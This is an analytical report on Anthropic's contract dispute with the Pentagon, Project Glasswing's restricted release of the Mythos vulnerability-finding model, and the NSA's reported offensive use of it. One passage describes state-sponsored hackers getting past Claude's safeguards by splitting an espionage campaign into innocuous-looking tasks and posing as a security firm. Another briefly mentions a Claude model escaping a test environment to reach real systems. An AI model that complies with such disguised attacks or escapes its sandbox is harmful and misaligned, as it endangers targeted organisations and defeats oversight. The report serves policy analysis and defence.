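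Lin gave much less weight to such refusals. The government had repeatedly cited trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but she found that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. That incident is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a military operation. Katsas's concern about training is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But the concern applies to every company that trains a model, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, unless the company's insistence on its terms made such a change more likely.

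The courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's public campaigning for AI safety for years, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this argument. Lin relied on Michael's four-page memo, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The memo is stronger evidence than the timing. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and publicly criticised the government, so the timing can't show which of the two the Pentagon was responding to.

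The conflict arises partly because the two statutes differ. It is easier to say that a supplier may "manipulate" its own product than to call the supplier an adversary. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, concluded that even the broader law did not authorise the exclusion. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind.

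On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably agree to rehear the case, and noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

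For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid its use on defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's judgment prevents civilian agencies from enforcing Trump's order, but doesn't oblige them to buy from Anthropic. The government has acted inconsistently, since the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos in the spring.

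### What other companies accepted

Hegseth was right that he had alternatives. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement by late February and Google was close to one, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In an internal post for which he later apologised, Amodei told staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". A safety layer is usually software that checks requests or answers and can block some of them. How much it limits the military depends on who controls it and whether officials can switch it off.

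In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so these agreements presumably allow any lawful use. A company could agree to this and still train its model to refuse certain tasks, or offer the model only with a safety layer. Too little of the contracts is public to compare the companies' protections, or to tell whether any company kept an enforceable limit that Anthropic would have accepted.

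These deals don't show that the other companies consider the two disputed uses safe. Some may trust existing law, and others may simply want the business. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic.

### Whether a contract can control military use

A supplier can enforce a limit only if it can find out when the customer breaks it. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do on a classified network. It would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, or from someone with the right clearance who was willing to report it. The Anthropic executive who questioned the use of Claude in an operation put the question to another company. Michael then cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic, so other suppliers may hesitate to ask.

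Anthropic might not be able to stop a breach even if it found one. It could end the contract or go to court, but it can't alter or shut down the installed copy of Claude, which would keep working. Much of the evidence would also be classified. In many cases, the companies that run the Pentagon's platforms had accepted the usage policy, so Anthropic might first have to pursue a business partner rather than the department.

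Anthropic's strongest remedy would be to withhold its next model. Anthropic can't patch an installed Claude model like ordinary software but must train a complete replacement, and the Pentagon would fall behind if it couldn't get one. Withholding the model would give Anthropic less leverage if a rival had one that was nearly as good. The remedy would also take months to have an effect, too late to stop an operation already under way.

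The remedy can hurt the supplier more than the customer. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon could move the work to another company within 180 days and use that company's model for the purposes Anthropic prohibits. The limit would be hard to avoid only if several leading suppliers insisted on it, and each would have a reason to give way first.

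Even under Lin's judgment, the Pentagon can choose a supplier that accepts its terms. If the judgment survives, it would protect a company from being labelled a saboteur for refusing those terms, but it wouldn't preserve the company's limits on use. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusal riskier, because a supplier could also lose its subcontracts for Pentagon work.

Hegseth's objection to a private veto has some force even for people who support Anthropic's two prohibitions. They were chosen by company executives whom voters can't remove, and another company might use the same power to forbid something the public wants the military to do. Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and cleared inspectors and congressional committees could check uses that the supplier can't see. Until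 Congress acts, a supplier that objects to a lawful use can only refuse to let its own model be used for it and make the disagreement public.

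## Project Glasswing: a company chooses who may use a flaw-finding model

Anthropic had little power over a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A developer has much more control before release, and Anthropic used that control with Mythos. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, a programme that would give selected organisations that build or defend important software access to the model, instead of offering it to the public. The decision was Anthropic's own, and its only basis was a company's ordinary right to choose its customers.

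### What Mythos could do in April 2026

Anthropic tested Mythos mainly on real software, because the model already scored close to the maximum on the company's benchmarks. Finding a previously unknown flaw also shows that a model isn't repeating an answer from its training data. Carlini and colleagues put each program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection, and gave Mythos a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test for possible flaws and, if it found one, wrote a report with a demonstration attack. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered out trivial findings.

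Mythos improved most at writing exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had since repaired them. When the researchers had Opus 4.6 try to exploit the old flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced working exploits 181 times. That count may include repeats of the same attack, and the exploits targeted only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser with all its defences.

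Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and no higher level, while Mythos reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, cite this kind of skill as a main reason for the restricted release. They worried most that Mythos could combine small footholds into a complete attack.

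Mozilla also used an early version of Mythos to look for new flaws. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had helped find for Firefox 148, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports, but no human team could have found so many so quickly.

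Britain's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos on the 32-step simulated company network it later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that nobody was defending the network and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. Mythos failed a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack a power station.

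These simulations have no defenders, and they soon became too easy to show how far the newest models had advanced. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also performed near the top of the institute's tests. The strongest closed models did about as well in July, when the institute compared them with Kimi K3.

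### Who received it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, names eleven outside partners. They are the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to Mythos, for use on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

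Large technology companies were a sensible place to start, because one repair to Windows or Amazon's cloud protects many people. But the first group included few organisations from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many from those sectors, across more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

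Even then, only about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need them. A small town's water company doesn't affect 100 million people, but an attack on it could be just as serious for its customers.

### Ways to restrict access

Besides inviting partners, a developer can restrict a model by keeping it in-house and sharing only what the model finds, as Anthropic does when it scans open-source projects. It can also build the model into a product with a narrower purpose. In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Or a developer can sell a model to everyone with filters that refuse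 most hacking requests, and relax the filters for customers it has checked.

Anthropic now relies mostly on filters and checks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that Glasswing would merge with a separate programme for security professionals. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes the three resulting tiers:

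| Tier | Who can apply | What the filters allow | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised test break-ins, but not ransomware or physical damage | A few weeks |
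| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, telecoms networks and bank transfers | Nearly everything | Jointly with the US government |

Hospitals and individual researchers can now apply, which partly answers the complaint about who was left out. Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier.

Anthropic tested the tiers on a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. The filters on its public model stopped every trial at the first request. They stopped 46 of 50 trials in the Defense tier and none in the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did without filters. The main protection against misuse in the Red Team tier is therefore the background check, along with monitoring afterwards. Customers must let Anthropic keep their data to check for misuse, although the company plans an option without data retention.

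### How much time the partners gained

Restricted access helps defenders only if they can finish repairs before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the average time to repair a serious flaw found by Mythos at two weeks. Users then have to install the repair. In the Verizon study, the median organisation took 43 days to deal fully with flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and there is little reason to expect faster work on less urgent ones. The two periods add up to 57 days, while Microsoft assumed that the rest of the world would catch up by 31 May, 54 days after the launch. On those figures, even a flaw that a partner found on the first day would still have been open in about half of organisations when the head start ended. Some partners had received Mythos several weeks before the announcement, which would have given them more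 time.

The length of the head start also depends on who is catching up. GPT-5.5 was close behind by spring, but OpenAI limits its use for hacking. Attackers can remove the limits on open-weight models, but those models had been slower to catch up. In July, Kimi K3 did not get as far through the institute's simulated network as Mythos had in April. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

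The developer must also prevent people from stealing the model or posing as legitimate customers to use it, and the partners need to control the important code. Microsoft can repair Windows itself, but a bank that finds a flaw in an open-source library has to persuade a volunteer to fix it, and the volunteer may not have access to Mythos.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Partners found far more flaws than anyone had fixed. In a survey, some partners told Anthropic that they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, over 33,000 of them serious. Fewer than half of those partners disclosed how many they had repaired, so the total number of repairs, the most important figure for the largest part of the programme, is missing. Indirect evidence suggests that the number is substantial, because companies usually publish a flaw in their own product when they have a repair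 for it. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

Anthropic's running totals make progress easier to measure in open-source software, where repairs are slow even for serious flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers and knew of repairs for 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to write repairs. By contrast, business customers used an ordinary, publicly available model to repair more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of Claude Security's launch. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to those customers fixing their own code, which meant they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

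The quality of the findings also looked worse as their number grew. In April, human reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated as serious. They judged 91% to be real flaws but only 62% to be real and serious. Either the first batch was unusually good or the model is less reliable on a wider range of software. Either way, maintainers have more sorting to do than the April figure suggested.

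Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been the programme's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with the 217 entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, only 15 more than in September. The comparison is harsher than the evidence supports, because most of those findings are candidates that nobody has yet reported, so maintainers have had no chance to fix them. Anthropic also counts 629 fixes on the same site, and it isn't clear why this differs from the ledger's 217. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

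Garrity's argument about the burden on maintainers has better support. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans whose results the projects check themselves. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had checked 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's published accuracy of 94% covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, so it's a poor guide to the accuracy of unreviewed scans.

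The ledger also listed two duplicates in early September and more than 1,650, over a fifth of all entries, by November. Garrity thinks that other people found and fixed many of these flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If so, an intelligence agency that keeps such a flaw secret should expect others to find it fairly soon. But some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic recorded twice, and the totals don't separate these from flaws that others found.

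### Whether attackers or defenders gained

Attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that AI finds. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks using 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, about the same rate as for flaws in general. By November it had seen attacks using two of the 442 flaws whose discovery it could trace to Anthropic. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for the time being, helping research more than attacks (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

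That evidence covers only part of the question. The count leaves out flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret, and attacks that nobody noticed. It also leaves out attackers who use AI to write convincing emails or to exploit old flaws faster. And if restricted access worked as intended, few attackers would have had a model like Mythos in those months anyway.

Average figures can also hide organisations that are becoming less safe. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that well-equipped companies may become much safer while "trailing-edge" organisations, which depend on old software and have few security staff, become easier targets. Many of them have been safe partly because they weren't worth an expert attacker's time. AI reduces the work each attack takes, which can make them worth attacking.

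Glasswing could add to their difficulties, because a published repair shows attackers an existing flaw that they would otherwise have had to find themselves. Suppose a regional hospital's software receives ten repairs for serious flaws a month, and the hospital takes 43 days to install each one. At any time, it has about 14 publicly known flaws that it hasn't yet repaired. If the number of repairs rises 3.5-fold, as in Emberson's count, it has about 50. To get back to 14, it would have to install each repair within about 12 days.

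The evidence so far suggests that firms that write their own software and have staff to repair it have gained the most. How much other organisations benefit depends on how quickly repairs reach them and whether they install them. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and it started another programme to provide engineers and tools to infrastructure operators.

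### OpenAI's thresholds and trusted access

OpenAI published criteria for dangerous cyber capability well before Mythos. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

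In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It released the model with filters and started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals. OpenAI began with a wide release and checks on individuals, while Anthropic began with a short list of institutions. The difference had narrowed by 9 June, when Anthropic announced a wider release of a Mythos-class model called Fable 5. Both companies were by then moving towards selective access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

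When a company publishes its thresholds, outsiders can compare its later decisions with what it promised, but the wording leaves a lot to judgement. For example, two honest reviewers could classify Mythos Preview differently under OpenAI's definition of Critical. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser, which sounds close to that definition. But it failed to produce a working exploit from a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates customers' programs on a shared cloud server.

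Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group advises on such questions and the company's leaders decide. The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. That clause is meant to keep a careful company from falling behind for no benefit to the public, but it makes the threshold depend partly on what rivals do.

### What companies learn about state hackers

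A company that runs its model on its own servers can see some of what its customers do, including customers who work for foreign governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that the company detected in mid-September and judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

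The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

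Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities over about ten days. Outsiders could verify very little of its account. The report didn't name the victims, explain in detail why Anthropic blamed China, or include the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could have searched for in their own records. It also first said that the attack made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands in total, often several per second. There are sound reasons to protect victims and detection methods, but the same company ran the service, investigated the misuse and chose which facts to publish.

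An intelligence service that can set up a convincing company could also use the false story about a security firm to apply for Red Team Access, where the filters would stop very little. That story would be harder to get past Anthropic's background checks than it was to get past Claude, but foreign spies have more time and money than most impostors.

Public reports of this kind are also likely to feature some countries more than others. Companies report use that breaks their terms, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. If an American agency used a licensed model to run the same campaign against thirty Chinese targets, the terms would permit it, and if the model ran on a classified network, Anthropic wouldn't see it. Developers also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

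Anthropic sometimes publishes facts that embarrass it. Anthropic's *Security*, an index of its announcements, includes a July 2026 account of three cases in which a Claude model got out of a test environment and accessed real systems, and a September report on eight months of attempts to misuse Claude. But even a frank report may come too late for the people it concerns to act on it.

### Objections to the company's choice

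No voter or legislature gave Anthropic the job of deciding which hospitals, banks and governments would get better defences first. Organisations it left out in April had nobody to appeal to. Anthropic could fairly justify its role in the first weeks by arguing that someone had to decide quickly, and that the alternatives were to release the model to everyone, including attackers, or to no one. That argument is weaker for a programme that has lasted eight months, because the company could have handed the choice to someone else in that time.

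Anthropic also profits from the arrangement. Its partners become paying customers once their credits run out, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell attracts publicity. Garrity has wondered whether Glasswing was mainly marketing, though VulnCheck has its own commercial interest because it sells advice on which flaws to fix first. The AI Security Institute and Mozilla both found a real jump in the model's ability, so more than marketing was involved. Their tests don't show that Anthropic picked the partners who would reduce the most risk, and a neutral body might have included water companies before a second cybersecurity vendor.

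That choice of vendors could raise a competition problem. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and for two months they could use a model that many of their rivals couldn't buy. Axios calls the AI companies a new centre of power in cybersecurity for this reason. American law generally lets a company that acts alone choose its customers. A rival would have a better case if it could show that Anthropic was using a dominant market position to shut out competition, or that the partners had agreed among themselves whom to exclude. The partner list alone proves neither, and a security purpose would help the defence but wouldn't settle the case.

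Anthropic has responded to the charge that it favours large firms by saying that their code protects the most people. Its donations, free scans and the $35 million open-source fund it announced in August give some help to smaller projects. Its October tiers helped more, because they let small organisations apply. But volunteers who receive free scans still need time to check the results, and model credits don't pay for that time.

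At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be best placed to run this work. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and require partners to report how many flaws they have fixed. By October Anthropic was still running the programme and had brought in the US government to help review applicants for the top tier. The government has the clearance to check for foreign spies, but some of its agencies want to use flaws for espionage. It therefore has less reason than an independent body to favour foreign defenders whose systems those agencies may want to break into.

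## The NSA's reported use of Mythos for offensive operations

Anthropic named only some of the organisations that received Mythos in April 2026. The NSA was one of those it did not name, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By June, journalists were reporting that Anthropic engineers worked inside the agency and that the NSA wanted to use the model to break into foreign networks. The NSA also protects American systems, many of which run the same software as its foreign targets.

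### What is known, and from whom

On 19 April, Axios cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One of them said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Bloomberg then reported that the NSA had tested Mythos on Microsoft's software. According to eWeek, the agency compared Mythos with its other tools and liked its speed. Such tests are as consistent with defence as with attack, because the government depends on Microsoft's products.

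The Financial Times reported the offensive work in early June, citing people familiar with the arrangement. About six Anthropic engineers were helping NSA staff use Mythos and adapt it for "specialized applications", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with any operation under way.

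In August, current and former officials described the work to the New York Times as experimental. They said the NSA was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An evaluation could mean studying a replica built from data the agency already holds, or probing the real network, which would itself be an operation. The reports make it likely that the NSA was preparing Mythos for offensive use, but they don't establish that it has used the model in a live attack.

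These accounts are consistent, though the newspapers may have shared some sources. Better evidence that the government has used Mythos on classified networks comes from Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He said publicly in June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) cites an official who said that Mythos found flaws within hours, but did not say that it exploited them that fast. According to both corrections,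 the test did take place, but it was defensive, so it is not evidence of attacks abroad.

### One flaw inside the agency

The NSA tells companies that it brings "a hacker mindset to defense". Its staff need the same skill to break into systems abroad, and a single search with a model that finds flaws can serve both defence and attack.

Suppose an NSA red team, a group that attacks the agency's own networks to test them, uses Mythos to attack a SharePoint server. The model finds a flaw that would let an outsider read every document on the server. The agency can protect its own server at once, perhaps by disconnecting it from other networks. Only Microsoft can fix the product for everyone else, and Microsoft doesn't know about the flaw.

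The NSA's intelligence staff know of a foreign ministry that uses SharePoint. The agency must first decide internally whether to recommend disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret to the other members of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. If its defenders and hackers disagree, the decision can go to Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's cyber forces. U.S. Cyber Command defends the joint post because it lets one officer "make and execute decisions at the speed of war". That helps during a conflict, but a slower decision in which somebody represents the hospitals and companies that use SharePoint might serve them better.

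The other agencies learn of the flaw only when the NSA submits it. The interagency board decides only if one of them objects and the experts can't agree. The Department of Energy, for example, might object on behalf of power companies.

If the agencies keep the flaw secret, Microsoft may soon find it anyway. About 50 of Microsoft's full-time employees had access to Mythos in May, according to slides ProPublica obtained, so the company and the NSA may have been running the same model on the same products at the same time. On 14 July Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws, only seven of which it had rated low or moderate. A monthly update could therefore fix a critical flaw that the NSA had kept secret. Several moderate flaws that work only in combination might last much longer, and so be more worth keeping secret, because Microsoft planned to fix moderate flaws last.

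The equities process would never review many of the weaknesses in foreign networks. A ministry may have failed to install an old patch, chosen a poor password or left a server open by mistake. Mythos could help the NSA exploit all of these without keeping any software flaw secret from its maker. If the agency mostly uses the model this way, the harm to American software users is small. No public figures show whether it does.

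An Anthropic engineer posted to the agency could face the same conflict. Someone at the company's offices who sees Mythos find a serious flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, but inside the NSA the finding would probably be secret, and the engineer would need permission to report it. The agency might also argue that it had obtained the flaw under a partner agreement, which could exempt the flaw from the board's review. The published charter doesn't specify how to treat a flaw that a supplier's employee and an agency's analyst find together.

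### Approval from the White House

The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. US officials told the New York Times that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, nevertheless authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model (*White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Dario Amodei on 17 April to discuss the government's use of Mythos.

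A chief of staff is not in the military chain of command, so Wiles presumably acted for the president. The article cites no statute, order or written waiver. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the Pentagon's ban exempted deliveries to the NSA, but doesn't identify who granted the exemption. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out would cover the continued use of older Claude models in the spring, but it doesn't explain why the NSA was adopting a new one.

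One reason was a shortage of computer chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the intelligence agencies' classified data centres lacked, while Mythos could also run on the previous generation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also didn't cover the NSA. Giving up Mythos would have left the agency without an equally capable replacement, which may explain why the White House made an exception to a policy that Trump had announced.

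### Two sets of terms

At least some of the NSA's early use of Mythos came under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had created to find and repair flaws. The official who corrected Warner's account said that this programme gave the NSA's red teams their authority to use the model. Anthropic had offered it to the unnamed participants for use on their own code and on open-source code. Microsoft's code is neither, although the NSA could argue that scanning the Microsoft products on its own networks fitted the programme's purpose. Looking for a way into an Iranian network clearly would not fit that purpose, so if the agency kept to its agreements, it must have done the offensive work under other terms.

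Those terms were probably in a classified contract that Anthropic and the government were finalising in May. According to the officials who spoke to the New York Times, the contract omits the phrase "any lawful use", over which the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out, and bars the agency from using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. White House officials saw no need for the Pentagon's phrase because the law already restricts how the NSA and the CIA collect information on Americans. Anthropic seems to have obtained from an intelligence agency one of the two limits the Pentagon had refused. The other limit, on autonomous weapons, does not appear in the officials' account.

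The limit on Americans' data may be hard to apply. A foreign mail server can contain letters from Americans, and an agent searching it cannot identify them before reading them. The same problem arises in work that the NSA discusses openly. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in September the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate described using AI to sort through huge collections of data, a task that can take analysts days or weeks. Outsiders can't read the contract's wording, so they can't tell whether it forbids any contact with Americans' data or only deliberate searches for it.

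Anthropic had already allowed the Pentagon to use its models for offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder, the company probably sees no conflict with its values, because it had argued mainly for protecting Americans. The arrangement fits less well with how the company introduced Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), an Anthropic official in April described the restricted release as a chance to "give a shot in the arm to defense" and would not say whether the company had briefed the Pentagon.

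### What Anthropic can see

As with the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic can't see the NSA's requests if Mythos runs on a classified network. The company's engineers inside the agency would see some of the work, but secrecy rules would presumably stop them from describing it to colleagues without clearance. The executives who write Anthropic's usage policy might therefore not know how the NSA uses the model, even though some of their employees would.

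Anthropic might learn more with engineers at the NSA than without them, since executives with security clearances may receive some reports from them. But the engineers' job is to make the model useful to the agency, and nothing published gives them authority to inspect or stop operations. Anthropic says Mythos worked without human steering to find nearly all of the flaws the company has described, so the NSA probably needs the engineers more to connect the model to the agency's tools than to find flaws.

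The NSA did not fully control its access to Mythos. In June, some of its analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5 after the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models. The agency may have kept access to older versions under earlier arrangements, and the administration later lifted the restrictions. The interruption resulted from White House policy, not from any judgement by Anthropic about how the NSA was using the model.

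### "Access to all the models"

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in Maryland on 27 August, adding that the agency would use it, according to Defense One. He said many conversations were under way with the industry, especially with frontier model companies. He didn't name the companies, say which models the agency uses, or disclose whether it had received an unreleased one.

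Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model on the company's own servers, where the developer could watch for misuse. It might install a copy in a government system, where the developer probably couldn't. Or it might receive a model only to test the security of classified networks. A developer that agrees only to such testing has not agreed to help with espionage. Kosiba's remark doesn't distinguish between these kinds of access.

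For around two months, the NSA, which exploits flaws, had Mythos while CISA, the main civilian agency for getting them repaired, did not. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model in April while CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, lacked it. CISA received Mythos Preview in about the second week of June but still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

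Kosiba promised that humans would "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. That addresses illegal surveillance but does less about the SharePoint flaw, which the agency could legally keep secret.

### Rivals, leaks and Congress

Supporters of the arrangement argue that America's adversaries will use such models whether or not the NSA does, and that an early lead is valuable. China-linked hackers already use AI tools. In December officials tied one such tool, Artex, to breaches at the CIA and the FBI, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race* reports that Kosiba has separately warned of a Chinese threat "in every domain". Spying on foreign governments is also one of the NSA's lawful missions, and nobody expects it to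 announce its methods in advance.

The argument about rivals is a good reason for the NSA to have the model, but a weaker reason to keep secret the flaws the model finds. Adversaries with similar tools may find the same flaws, and fixing them would protect everyone, including the CIA and the FBI.

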